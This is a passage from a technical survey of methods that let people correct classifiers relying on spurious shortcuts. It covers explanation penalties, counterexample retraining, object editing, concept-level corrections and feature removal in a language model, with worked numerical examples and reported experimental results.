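If λ is too large, cross-entropy becomes negligible next to the penalty, and the model does no better than guessing. The two-feature model could avoid this by setting w2 to 0, which removes the penalty and leaves w1 free to fit the labels. This is harder for a network because the same weights process masked and unmasked corners, so a very strong penalty can also suppress useful responses.

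Adding the penalty late can also disrupt training. Friedrich and colleagues trained networks on decoy data for 50 passes without corrections and then switched the penalty on. The right-reasons loss rose sharply, and accuracy fell before recovering. They think more tuning would prevent this disruption. It is likely to occur in XIL systems because users can only correct a model that has already learned something.

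### Finding another explanation without masks

Sometimes nobody knows which parts are irrelevant. For this case, Ross and colleagues propose a procedure called find-another-explanation, which produces several models that rely on different features:

1. Train a model normally, with an empty mask.
2. Compute its input gradients on every training example, and mask the parts whose gradient is at least a set fraction of the largest one in that example. The researchers often used 0.67, which masked 2 to 5% of the parts.
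3. Train another model with this mask.
4. Add the parts that the new model relies on most, and repeat until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing.

A domain expert then examines the models and picks the one with the best reasons. The expert only has to recognize a good explanation, not mark the faults in hundreds of examples.

On the coloured pictures, the first model learned the corner rule and the second learned the top-row rule. The third was trained with both rules masked and λ raised from 1,000 to 1,000,000. Its explanations were noisy and its predictions were no better than chance. On the combined iris and tumour measurements, later models were less accurate than the first on the training data but more accurate on test data without the iris measurements. On the decoy digits, one repetition restored normal accuracy, although by the last repetition some explanations pointed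 to the grey squares again.

The procedure works best when each model relies on only one cue. If a model uses the shortcut and the genuine evidence together, step 2 masks both, and the next model can use neither. The expert's choice is also essential, because accuracy on data that share the shortcut would favour the wrong model. On the newsgroup posts, training accuracy mostly stayed high across the models while test accuracy was unstable. Even when no model is clearly best, the set can help people choose which examples to review. Ross and colleagues suggest starting with those on which the models disagree, because they might reveal confident mistakes that a single model's uncertainty would not.

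### Moving the penalty to a deeper layer

Input gradients treat every pixel separately, but people do not see pictures that way. Schramowski and colleagues moved the penalty to the last convolutional layer, which Grad-CAM uses for its heatmaps. The formula is almost the same, but it takes the derivative with respect to that layer's values instead of the pixels, and those values represent larger visual patterns. The correction also acts close to the explanation the user saw. However, the mask has to fit the layer's coarse grid, so a cell that contains both leaf and background must count as one or the other.

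Schramowski and colleagues also weighted the classes, because only about 26% of their leaves were healthy. Without such weights, the more common class would dominate both the cross-entropy and the penalty.

Their leaf experiment shows that a penalty cannot make up for information missing from the data. They trained one network on ordinary colour photographs and another on hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths. With the penalty, the hyperspectral network shifted its focus from the gel to the leaf, but no setting they tried made the colour network ignore the background completely. The researchers attribute this to the difference in what the two kinds of image record about the leaf, since the corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths outside the visible range.

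### Penalizing groups of inputs

A mask marks which pixels a model should ignore, but some shortcuts occupy the same pixels as the genuine evidence. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, gave each handwritten digit its own colour in the training set and inverted the colours in the test set. A mask over the coloured pixels would also hide the digit.

Contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP) measures the contribution of a chosen group of inputs. It splits each layer's output into a part from the group and a part from everything else, and passes both parts to the next layer. The two final parts add up to the network's original output. In the two-feature model with weights (1, 3), the score of 4 splits into 3 from the masked feature and 1 from the other. The user supplies a target for each group, usually zero, and the loss grows with the absolute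 difference between the group's rescaled contribution and the target.

For the coloured digits, Rieger and colleagues penalized the contributions of single pixels. One pixel can reveal a colour but not a shape, so the network had to rely more on combinations of pixels. This raised test accuracy from almost zero to 31%, whereas penalizing input gradients had no effect. A programmer wrote this correction as a general rule, and it is hard to see how a user could have expressed it by marking a saliency map.

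A target can also be set to increase a model's reliance on a feature. Rieger and colleagues used data on whether defendants reoffended within two years to measure how often models recommended prison for people who did not reoffend. Among these people, an ordinary network recommended prison for 47% of black defendants and 22% of white defendants. Hiding race from the network hardly helped (44% and 23%), because other features, such as age, are distributed differently in the two racial groups. Training the network to rely more on race and its interactions with other features lowered the rates to 39% and 20%. A user who marked race as irrelevant would therefore have requested the less effective correction.

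CDEP computes contributions on the way forward through the network, so training needs only ordinary derivatives. The right-reasons loss contains a derivative already, and training has to differentiate it again. Rieger and colleagues present CDEP as often far faster and lighter than gradient methods, but their own measurements on the decoy digits point the other way:

| | Ordinary training | Input gradients | CDEP |
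|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per pass through the data | 4.7 | 11.2 | 17.1 |
| Peak memory (GB) | 0.027 | 0.046 | 0.068 |

CDEP's claimed advantage applies when a developer adapts a large pretrained network by freezing its early layers and training only the last few. CDEP then needs no gradients for the frozen layers, while a penalty on input gradients still requires computing gradients all the way back to the pixels. When the researchers used input gradients to train a large network on skin photographs, memory limits restricted them to 16 images at a time, which also kept them from trying many settings.

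CDEP also has a λ to tune. Rieger and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 10,000, keeping each fixed during training. They expect that setting λ in proportion to the ordinary loss could make training more stable.

### Penalizing influence on training

Input gradients describe only the finished model. In *Right for Better Reasons*, Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021) argue that a correction should also consider how the model learned to rely on the feature. They use influence functions, a statistical tool that estimates how a model would change if one of its training examples changed slightly.

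The full calculation requires the inverse of the Hessian, a table of second derivatives of the loss for every pair of weights. A network with a million weights has a trillion such pairs. Shao and colleagues avoid computing the inverse by replacing it with the identity matrix. The remaining term measures how a change to an input value would alter the direction in which training pushes the weights. They multiply this by the input gradient, apply the mask and square the result. The penalty is therefore large only when a masked part both affects the prediction and strongly affects training.

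For the shortcut model with weights (1, 3), this penalty is 0.065 instead of 8.36, so λ would have to exceed about 0.18 to reverse the preference. In their experiments, Shao and colleagues used values of λ from 0.000000001 to 100,000,000 for their own method, and from 0.0001 to 1,000 for input gradients. Anyone applying the method to new data would have little idea which λ to try first without measuring both terms.

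The mask in this method can contain −1 as well as 0 and 1, and Shao and colleagues write that −1 favours a feature. But in the printed formula the mask is inside the squared term, so −1 and 1 produce the same penalty. In their colour and decoy experiments, they marked only irrelevant parts.

On the decoy digits, the method corrected the network in fewer passes through the data than input gradients did, but the whole run took nine minutes, compared with seven for input gradients. The network was small, with hidden layers of ten and five units. In their comparison, Friedrich and colleagues found the method slow and demanding, and they had to cap the loss to stop the gradients from growing out of control.

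### Rewarding the right regions

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, took the opposite approach and rewarded networks for using what people had found relevant. They worked with networks that answer questions about pictures. Shown green bananas and asked "What colour are the bananas?", such a network may answer "yellow" because of the words in the question. The error doesn't come from any region of the picture, so a user would have nothing to mask.

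Earlier researchers had shown people blurred pictures and recorded which areas they sharpened to answer a question. The records covered about 40,500 picture-question pairs, roughly 6% of the dataset. HINT (human importance-aware network tuning) uses these records to score each region of a picture by comparing people's attention inside the region with their attention outside it. It also calculates the network's score for each region from the gradient of the correct answer with respect to the region's features.

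People's importance scores and the network's have different scales, so HINT compares only their order. Suppose people considered the bananas more important than the fruit stand, but the network's scores are 0.2 for the bananas and 0.5 for the stand. This pair adds 0.3 to the loss. Once the bananas score higher, the pair adds nothing, even if the stand is only slightly behind. A network can therefore have zero HINT loss and still use a shortcut as its second most important reason. This may help explain why Friedrich and colleagues saw no improvement from HINT on the decoy clothing pictures.

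In HINT, λ multiplies the ordinary loss, so a larger value weakens the correction. Selvaraju and colleagues set it to 10 for question answering.

They also tried a simpler method, training the network's attention mechanism to match people's attention. This mechanism sets how strongly each image region feeds into the later layers. The training did not make the network less dependent on the wording of the question, since the later layers could still ignore what they received. HINT's gradients also pass through those layers, so it corrects the whole route from the region to the answer.

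### Penalizing an explanation built into the network

A more recent variant uses an explanation built into the model. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) compared Grad-CAM with bounded logit attention, a trainable component that selects features in the last convolutional layer. The prediction depends on this selection, so the explanation is part of the computation rather than an estimate made afterwards.

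In one experiment, researchers trained networks to label people in photographs as male or female and penalized reliance on anything outside the person's outline. A program supplied the masks marking these outlines, five pictures at a time. The share of background pixels with high saliency fell from 31% to 19–23%, and accuracy fell from 74.6% to 68.4–72.4%. Using the built-in explanation gave slightly higher accuracy than using Grad-CAM, but with only 257 test pictures, a difference of one or two points could be chance.

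With both explanation methods, correcting confident, correct predictions gave about two and a half points higher accuracy and less saliency on the background than correcting uncertain ones. The differences are again small, but they fit the argument that uncertainty sampling tends to miss shortcuts.

The person's outline includes clothing, so the penalty could not discourage the networks from judging people by what they wore. Satriani and colleagues also combined the penalty with altered copies of the training pictures. One version, which used the built-in explanation, kept accuracy near its original level (74.9%) while reducing the share of highlighted background to 18%.

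### What each method requires

| Method | What the loss acts on | What a person supplies | Suitable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-reasons loss | Input gradients | Irrelevant parts | Differentiable models |
| Grad-CAM version | Gradients at the last convolutional layer | Irrelevant regions | Convolutional networks |
| CDEP | Contributions of groups of inputs | Groups and target scores | Networks whose layers can be decomposed |
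| Right for Better Reasons | Input gradients times influence on training | Irrelevant parts | Differentiable models |
| HINT | Order of regions by gradient | Relative importance of regions | Differentiable models |

These methods need access to the model's weights. They don't work on a decision tree, which has no gradients, or on a model whose users can see only its predictions. A low penalty shows only that one measure of reliance has fallen, which can sometimes happen while the network still uses the shortcut.

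## Retraining on altered examples

Another way to apply a user's correction is to change the training data instead of the loss. CAIPI makes counterexamples, which are copies of a training example that keep its label but alter the part the user marked. The model trains on them like any other data, so the method needs no gradients and also works with decision trees.

### From two marked words to six new documents

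Suppose a classifier correctly assigns a short newsgroup post to atheism, and LIME highlights "posting", "host" and "evidence". The user marks the first two words as irrelevant. If c, the number of copies per marked part, is 3, CAIPI makes three copies in which another word replaces "posting" and three in which another word replaces "host". The rest of the text stays the same, and all six copies keep the label "atheism". CAIPI adds the copies and the original post to the labelled set and retrains the classifier. The user doesn't have to label the copies, because the user corrects an explanation only when the predicted label is right.

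Teso and Kersting let the program replace the marked part's value with a random one, a chosen alternative, or the value from another training example of the same class. Copying from the same class is risky when the marked part is a shortcut, because the other example may contain the same shortcut. In the decoy clothing pictures, for example, a patch copied from another boot would have the same shade.

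Each copy changes only one marked part. The copies without "posting" still contain "host", and those without "host" still contain "posting", so a model that recognizes atheism by either word would classify all six correctly. Replacing words also removes only half of the correlation. Some atheism posts now lack "posting", but no post about Christianity gains the word, so its presence remains a reliable sign of atheism. Randomizing a grey patch removes more of the correlation, because a boot can then get the shade used for bags.

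### What the copies do to a linear classifier

Teso and Kersting explain the effect with a linear max-margin classifier, also called a support vector machine. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and predicts the positive class if the total is above zero. Training finds the weights that leave the widest gap between the two classes. When a line can separate the classes, every positive training example scores at least 1, and those at the edge of the gap score exactly 1.

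Take two features, of which only the first is relevant. A user corrects the positive example (2, 3), and CAIPI makes the copies (2, 1) and (2, −1). If both copies lie at the edge of the gap, then

2w1 + w2 + b = 1

2w1 − w2 + b = 1

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 2w2 = 0, so the classifier ignores the irrelevant feature. The weight vector is perpendicular to the direction in which the copies differ.

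This holds only for pairs of copies at the edge. If the first copy scored 3 and the second scored 1, both would meet the requirement with w2 = 1. Copies further from the boundary don't influence the classifier. Teso and Kersting therefore suggest generating only the copies that would change the current model, but leave this to future work.

### Clothes, coloured corners and newsgroup posts

On decoy Fashion-MNIST, Teso and Kersting added one, three or five copies of every training picture, with randomized patches. A single copy raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%. With more copies, accuracy exceeded the 85% that the network reached with a penalty on input gradients. The program corrected the whole training set at once, so the experiment had no interactive loop. Adding five copies per picture also makes the training set six times as large.

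Teso and Kersting's second experiment did use active learning, with Ross and colleagues' five-by-five-pixel pictures, whose labels fit both the corner rule and the top-row rule. They treated each rule in turn as the correct one and marked any highlighted pixels that did not belong to it. They trained two kinds of support vector machine on features that recorded whether each pair of pixels had the same colour.

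Without corrections, the L1 machine, which penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, tended towards the top-row rule, which needs fewer features. Corrections moved it towards the corner rule, or helped it learn the top-row rule faster when that was the target. They had little effect on the L2 machine, which penalizes the sum of squared weights.

The choice of penalty matters when two features always agree. If they need a combined weight of 1, splitting it equally gives an L2 penalty of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, while putting it all on one feature gives a penalty of 1, so the L2 penalty favors using both. The L1 penalty is 1 for both solutions, so a few counterexamples can determine which one the machine learns. Teso and Kersting conclude that the L2 machine was not constrained enough, since it could fit the corrections and still learn both rules. Large neural networks may have the same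 problem, because they usually have enough capacity to learn several rules at once.

The third experiment used posts about atheism and Christianity, with logistic regression and uncertainty sampling. Explanations were consistently better with corrections than without, both on the posts the program selected and on the test set. But Teso and Kersting had removed the headers and footers, where words like "Posting" and "Host" tend to occur. They also used a statistical feature-selection method to label a fifth of the words as relevant. Such a method favours predictive words, so it could label as relevant a shortcut that a person would reject.

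Simulated users supplied complete and correct corrections in all three experiments.

### When more copies make no difference

In *CAIPI in Practice*, Slany, Ott and colleagues (2022) tested the algorithm on data without a planted shortcut. They built an interface in which a user confirms or rejects a prediction, asks for the explanation and redraws the highlighted region. The program then makes copies for training that contain only the region the user considers relevant, and rescales, rotates and shifts that region. This reverses Teso and Kersting's approach and depends on the user outlining everything that matters. Slany and colleagues also tested corrections to explanations of wrong predictions, which the original algorithm does not collect.

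A small network learned to tell chest scans from abdomen scans, and pullovers from T-shirts. It began with 100 labelled images and received 100 more, one per round. The table gives its highest test accuracy in each run, in per cent.

| Images and explanations corrected | No copies | 1 copy | 3 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans, correct predictions only | 96.02 | 95.42 | 94.51 | 96.75 |
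| Scans, all predictions | 96.83 | 97.48 | 96.92 | 97.52 |
| Clothes, correct predictions only | 95.64 | 94.79 | 95.40 | 94.95 |
| Clothes, all predictions | 94.33 | 95.02 | 94.24 | 94.10 |

The copies had no clear benefit. Without them, the two procedures for each kind of image are identical, yet their results differ by 0.8 points for scans and 1.3 for clothes. Only one of the twelve changes from the first column is larger than this difference, and it is a decrease. The overlap between the explanations and the correct regions did not clearly improve either. It stayed between about 40% and 45% for scans and between 63% and 66% for clothes.

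Slany and colleagues think ordinary active learning had left little for the corrections to improve. Their altered copies also moved the object around, although objects in the test images were mostly centred. The measure of explanation quality may have hidden some progress too, because it gave no credit to maps that highlighted everything except the object, even though a person could still read them correctly. The network matched the 94.67% reached by one trained on 14,000 scans, but it did so without any altered copies, so the corrections cannot explain why it needed fewer scans.

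Slany (2025), in *Enhancing Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, analysed the effect of counterexamples on random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Adding more counterexamples makes the boundary between the classes more likely to move, but it can move in the wrong direction. In a simulation, a filter that makes no copies of unusual examples could separate helpful counterexamples from unhelpful ones.

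Too few copies can also be a problem. If a user corrects 100 clothing pictures in a training set of 60,000 and c is 5, the 500 copies make up less than 1% of the enlarged set. Slany uses the term "catastrophic feedback forgetting" for cases in which corrections carry too little weight to affect the retrained model's predictions. Raising c gives corrections more weight, but it also multiplies the mistaken ones.

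### Adding and removing objects

Careless edits can create a new shortcut. In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) studied a network that detected 86.6% of tennis rackets in photographs with people but only 41.2% in photographs without them. To correct this, one could add copies of the racket pictures with grey boxes covering the people. Every picture with a grey box would then contain a racket, so the network could learn to look for boxes.

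SPIRE first measures how much the network relies on one object to detect another. When it covered the people in pictures that also showed a racket, the network's prediction for the racket changed 63% of the time. A user then judges once, for the whole dataset, whether the pattern is spurious. Among about 2,700 pairs of objects in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, SPIRE found 29 for which covering one object changed the prediction for the other at least 40% of the time. Some of the patterns were negative. For example, the network used the presence of a cat as evidence that there was no tie. A saliency map would have little to highlight when the absence of a cat makes the network more likely to predict a tie.

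SPIRE then adds edited pictures until the second object no longer helps predict the first. The table shows a set of 200 pictures before editing, after SPIRE, and after an earlier method that removes one of the two objects at random.

| Contents | Original | SPIRE | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Person only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
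| Neither | 90 | 90 | 110 |

At first, 90% of the pictures with a person contain a racket, compared with 10% of those without one. Random removal changes these figures to 62% and 33%, so a person is still a useful clue. After SPIRE, both figures are 50%. SPIRE covers the person in 40 copies and the racket in another 40, so a grey box doesn't help predict whether there is a racket. It balances the pasted objects in the same way.

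SPIRE brought only a small gain on the full COCO data. Plumb and colleagues measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model ranks true cases above false ones. Average precision rose from 46.2 to 47.3 on test data balanced in the same way, but fell from 64.1 to 63.7 on the original data. SPIRE had a much larger effect on a network that relied partly on aeroplanes to tell runways from streets, raising its average precision on balanced data from 48.9 to 83.2.

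The runway result is surprising because the edits did introduce a new cue. Removing an aeroplane cannot turn a runway into a street, so the program could not balance the boxes between the two classes. It covered every aeroplane with a box and pasted aeroplanes into the other pictures, so the boxes became as closely tied to runways as the aeroplanes had been. Plumb and colleagues tested the network on unedited photographs, so the improvement cannot come from recognizing boxes. A new cue may reduce the benefit of an edit, but it does not always cancel it.

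SPIRE normally needs an outline of every object it edits, which COCO provides. The researchers located coloured stickers in skin photographs by automatically grouping similar pixels. Balanced precision on these photographs rose from 71.0 to 76.4, but this test had to include edited images because too few photographs of malignant lesions had stickers.

### Random changes and worst-case changes

In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023), Heo, Piratla and colleagues argue that altered examples can correct a fault that gradient penalties miss. A penalty on input gradients flattens the model's output only at the training examples. A model that computes 3x² − 2x³, for instance, has a slope of zero at x = 0 and x = 1, but its output rises from 0 to 1 in between. If x were either 0 or 1 in every training example, the penalty would be zero even though the output depended entirely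 on x.

Strong smoothing, such as heavy weight decay, prevents these curves but also weakens the response to relevant features. On the diseased leaves, a network trained with a gradient penalty relied on only a small part of each leaf, which Heo and colleagues attribute to excessive smoothing. Their proof covers Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting smooth functions, and they found the same pattern in a small neural network.

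Training on altered examples avoids this by testing the model on values other than the original ones. The simplest version adds random noise to the masked part of each example. A stronger version searches for the change to the masked part that most increases the model's error, then trains on the altered example. This applies Teso and Kersting's idea of choosing influential copies, but the search uses gradients, so it no longer works with every model.

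Heo and colleagues compared these methods by their accuracy, in per cent, on whichever group of examples each handled worst.

| Training | Decoy digits | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Random noise | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Worst-case changes | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Worst-case changes and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

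The decoy in this test filled half of each picture instead of a small corner, which helps explain why random noise did so badly. Suppose D irrelevant features all equal the correct answer, and one relevant feature equals the answer plus a little noise with a variance of 1/K. If training adds independent noise with a variance of 1 to every irrelevant feature, a linear model gives the relevant feature a weight of K / (D + K). With K = 10, this weight is 0.91 for one irrelevant feature but only 0.10 for 90. The noise averages out across the 90 features, so the model can still recover the answer from them.

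The result depends on the noise being independent across features. If one random draw shifted all 90 features together, the noise would not average out, and the features' combined weight would be only 1/11. This is a reason to replace a marked region as a whole, for example by giving a patch a single new shade, rather than disturb each pixel separately.

Combining worst-case changes with a gradient penalty gave the best result on the digits and lesions. The penalty suppressed the model's response to the decoy but also weakened its response to the digit, which the altered examples helped preserve. However, Heo and colleagues chose their settings for the digits on validation pictures in which the decoy indicated a wrong label. A user who had not yet discovered the shortcut could not prepare such pictures.

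### Generating more realistic copies

Grey boxes, noise and cut-out objects look unnatural. Slany's 2025 work replaces them with images from a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and generates new images from such numbers. These images were more plausible and improved CAIPI's image classification. For tabular data, Slany uses a language model to write new rows, with logical rules to keep them valid. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) also uses generated counterexamples to discourage classifiers from relying on shortcuts. It cites several methods that edit images with diffusion models, which produce images by gradually removing noise.

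A realistic copy can still have the wrong label. An edit that removes a sticker might also smooth the irregular border that made a lesion look malignant. A generator trained on the same data may also have learned the shortcut. If most of its horse photographs have a source tag, it may add tags to new pictures of horses. Someone still has to check a sample of the copies, which uses up some of the time the program saved.

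Another option is to apply a user's correction to other existing images. Shaeri, Woo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Human-in-the-Loop Segmentation via Critic Feedback Signals*, do this for models that label every region of a street scene. When a user relabels a blue building that the model mistook for sky, the program also relabels similar regions in other images. Shaeri and colleagues report that this required a third to a quarter of the annotation work of standard retraining. But the program matches regions by colour and texture, the same superficial cues that misled the model, so it could relabel real sky as a building.

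Generative edits are most useful when the shortcut and the object occupy the same pixels, as in Rieger and colleagues' coloured digits. Recolouring a digit keeps its shape and label, but the user needs a way other than a mask to tell the program that colour is the problem.

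## Correcting concepts instead of pixels or words

A mask marks a region of the input, so it cannot separate the properties of an object in that region. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) describes a network that learns to recognize scenes with a large cube and a large cylinder. In every training picture, the large cube is grey. A saliency map highlights the cube, the correct object, whether the network relies on its shape, size or colour. If the user confirms the map, the network can keep using colour as a shortcut, but masking the cube would also remove the shape and size it needs.

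Rieger and colleagues' coloured digits pose the same problem. When a zero had the colour of the training nines, an ordinary network classified it as a nine, while the map highlighted the zero. To correct such a model, the user needs an explanation in terms of concepts, which are properties that people can name.

### A table of objects instead of a heat map

Stammer and colleagues split the model into an object detector and a classifier. The detector finds the objects in a picture and fills in a table, with a row for each object and columns for its position and its possible shapes, sizes, materials and colours. The classifier sees only the table. Integrated Gradients scores the table's entries instead of pixels, so the explanation can score "grey" separately from "cube". The user answers with a rule about the entries, which can apply to one picture, one class or the whole dataset. The program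 turns the rule into a mask over the table and adds an explanation loss, much as it would for pixels.

To test this, the team made CLEVR-Hans, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with simple solids. The smaller version, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes with 3,000 training pictures each:

- A large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is always grey in the training and validation pictures.
- A small sphere and a small metal cube. The sphere is always metal in the training and validation pictures.
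- A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere, with no shortcut.

In the test pictures, the cube's colour and the sphere's material vary. CLEVR-Hans7 has seven classes, four of them with shortcuts. Every model below scored at least 96% on the validation pictures, which contain the shortcuts.

| Test accuracy (%) | CLEVR-Hans3 | CLEVR-Hans7 |
|---|---|---|
| Image network | 70.3 | 84.5 |
| Image network, corrected saliency maps | 70.8 | 89.3 |
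| Table-based model | 81.7 | 91.0 |
| Table-based model, corrected entries | 91.3 | 95.0 |

On CLEVR-Hans3, correcting the saliency maps made the image network highlight the relevant objects but hardly changed its accuracy. On CLEVR-Hans7, the same correction raised accuracy by almost five points, so masks still have some use. The table-based model outperformed the image network even before correction, so some of its advantage comes from the table itself.

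The corrections also came close to giving the model the answer, because a simulated user supplied the complete class rule, such as "large cube and large cylinder". The object detector had learned from pictures labelled with every object's attributes, and photographs of real scenes rarely have such labels. When the researchers replaced the detector's output with a table of the correct attributes, the corrected classifier got almost every test picture right. Most of the errors left after correction therefore came from the detector misreading objects.

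A more realistic correction is a single rule that grey doesn't matter for any class. This raised accuracy on the grey-cube class from 53.0% to 83.5%, but overall accuracy rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. The three classes have equal numbers of test pictures, so average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to about 83%. Results also varied a lot between training runs. One short rule can replace thousands of masks, but the user has to check how it affects the classes it wasn't meant to fix.

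### Forbidding a learned image part

The table only works if someone has listed the concepts in advance. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) describes how to correct networks that learn their own concepts. A part-prototype network stores small parts of its training images, such as one bird's head. It compares every region of a new image with every stored part, keeps the best match for each part and adds up the weighted matches to score each class. If the network uses the sky to recognize a species, a patch of sky will be among its stored parts.

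The correction tool, ProtoPDebug, shows the user each stored part with the training images that match it best. The user can forbid the part, for one class or for all, or mark it as worth keeping. Retraining adds two terms to the loss. The forgetting loss grows with the strongest match between any of a class's stored parts and any forbidden part. The remembering loss falls as the weakest match between the class's stored parts and the parts to keep gets stronger.

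One formula for the match is e^(−γd²), where d is the distance between the network's internal representations of the two parts. With γ = 1, the match is 1 for identical parts and about 0.02 at a distance of 2. The forgetting loss therefore pushes stored parts away from the forbidden one. The list of forbidden parts carries over to later rounds, which discourages the network from relearning the same shortcut.

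Bontempelli and colleagues first added coloured squares to the training pictures of three out of five bird species. With ProtoPDebug, three corrections, one per square, made the network perform as well as one trained without squares. IAIA-BL, an earlier method that penalizes stored parts for matching masked pixels, did not reach that level even with a mask for every training picture. The comparison may slightly favour ProtoPDebug, because the researchers kept IAIA-BL's original penalty weight after other values gave inconsistent results.

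The published version of *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* then reports a test with real people and natural backgrounds. In each round, ten laypeople judged whether highlighted patches covered part of a bird or only background, and the program forbade a patch if 80% of them said background. The participants took about six seconds per image and agreed 96% of the time. After the first corrections, the network stopped using most of its old shortcuts but learned new ones, such as the sea for one species. After two rounds of corrections, people accepted every part. Average F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.69, and a measure of how precisely the stored parts matched the birds rose from 0.68 to 0.90.

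However, the researchers had chosen the five species most affected by background shortcuts, and their question already implied that background was irrelevant. Participants only had to recognize a bird. In a harder test, on chest X-rays of people with and without COVID-19, the researchers made the corrections themselves. F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54, a large gain that still leaves many errors.

A stored part is also still a piece of a picture, so it can be as ambiguous as a saliency map. If the network stored a grey cube, the user couldn't tell whether it was matching colour or shape, and forbidding the part would penalise cubes as well as greyness. If the other images that match the part include grey cylinders, the network is probably matching colour.

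### Overriding a concept and changing its use

A concept bottleneck model first predicts the values of listed concepts and then uses those values to predict the label. A user can replace a wrong concept value, and the model recalculates its answer. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), correcting two concepts on OAI, a collection of knee X-rays, reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

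Overriding a concept's value changes one prediction but not the model. Suppose a model adds 2 points to a knee's severity score for bone spurs. If its concept detector misses the bone spurs on one X-ray, a doctor can change the bone-spur value from 0 to 1, which raises the score by 2. The detector may miss them again on the next patient unless a program saves the override and retrains the detector with it.

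A shortcut such as the scanner mark needs a different correction, because the model detects the mark correctly but should not use it. To get a sensible score by overriding the concept, the doctor would have to record the mark as absent when it is present, for every patient from that hospital. Setting the mark's weight to 0 corrects all future predictions at once. If the second stage is a network without a single weight per concept, removing the mark's influence requires retraining, for example with a penalty on that influence.

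Models with similar accuracy can differ in how much overrides help them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that overrides helped less when the second stage was linear than when it was non-linear, even though the models had been about equally accurate beforehand.

Overrides can also fail because a concept's value carries extra information, a problem called leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes how these models predict each concept from a dedicated internal value, which is also what an override changes. Training makes the value good at predicting the concept but doesn't stop it from encoding other information. For example, a user might read both 0.91 and 0.97 as "striped wing" and see nothing to correct, while the second stage uses the difference between them to infer whether there is water in the background.

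*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) addresses leakage with penalties that limit how much information the concepts can carry. In simulated tests, accuracy rose steadily as a program replaced more groups of concepts with their true values. The paper presents this as evidence that the models rely on the concepts.

### Removing a direction from a trained network

Most image networks have neither a table of concepts nor a bottleneck, but their internal values can still encode a shortcut as a direction. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) uses such directions in a group of methods called class artifact compensation. The paper extends spectral relevance analysis, which groups similar saliency maps, to datasets with millions of images. A person judges whether a suspicious group shows a shortcut, such as a source tag. The program then collects images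 with and without the tag and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by the network's internal values. The classifier's weights give the direction of the tag.

One version of the method, P-ClArC, removes this direction with an extra layer and needs little or no retraining. Suppose a network represents an image with two numbers, and the tag's direction is v = (0.6, 0.8). An untagged image has the representation (1, 3), and adding the tag moves it five units along v, to (4, 7). To remove the direction, the layer multiplies each representation by v, adds up the results, and subtracts that many units of v:

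(1, 3) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.8, 0.6)

(4, 7) − 8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.8, 0.6)

The two images are now identical to the rest of the network. But the untagged image has changed too, although it needed no correction. If part of the evidence for a horse lies along v, the network loses that as well. This is likely if all the tagged examples show horses and none of the untagged ones do, because the linear classifier could then separate the two sets by whether they show a horse. Using horses in both sets reduces this risk.

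The other version, A-ClArC, adds the tag to examples of every class and continues training, so that the tag no longer helps predict the label. Counterexamples work on the same idea, but here the program can make the change inside the network. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that A-ClArC needs the extra training because the network would otherwise misclassify the altered examples from other classes. According to the same study, a later variant, RR-ClArC, generally works better than both. It applies the right-reasons loss to a concept by penalizing the network's sensitivity to the shortcut's direction.

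Anders and colleagues give another reason to work on internal representations. Other researchers had shown that a model's saliency maps can be changed almost arbitrarily without changing its predictions, so penalizing the maps cannot guarantee that the model stops using a feature. Changing the representation affects the prediction directly, though its success still depends on finding the right direction.

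### Switching off features in a language model

Class artifact compensation requires examples of a shortcut that someone has already noticed. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) developed SHIFT, a method that lets a person inspect and judge each feature a classifier uses. They trained a classifier on the internal representations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly.

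The individual numbers inside a language model rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a representation x as a sum of features:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Each v is a fixed direction, each f is the strength of that feature in the current text, and b is a constant. Training penalizes both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the features, so most strengths are zero for any given text. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as there were numbers in the representation. People rated the interpretability of the features most important to the biography task at 81.5 out of 100, compared with 36.0 for single neurons.

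SHIFT then has four steps:

1. A program estimates how much the classifier's performance would change if each feature were zero, and keeps the influential ones.
2. A person reads the texts that activate each feature most strongly, looks at the words it makes more likely, and judges whether it is relevant to the task.
3. The program sets the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, the program retrains the classifier on the original data.

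The program found 67 influential features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated language. The table shows the results as percentages, on test data with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. If a classifier ignored gender, its predictions would match gender 50% of the time.

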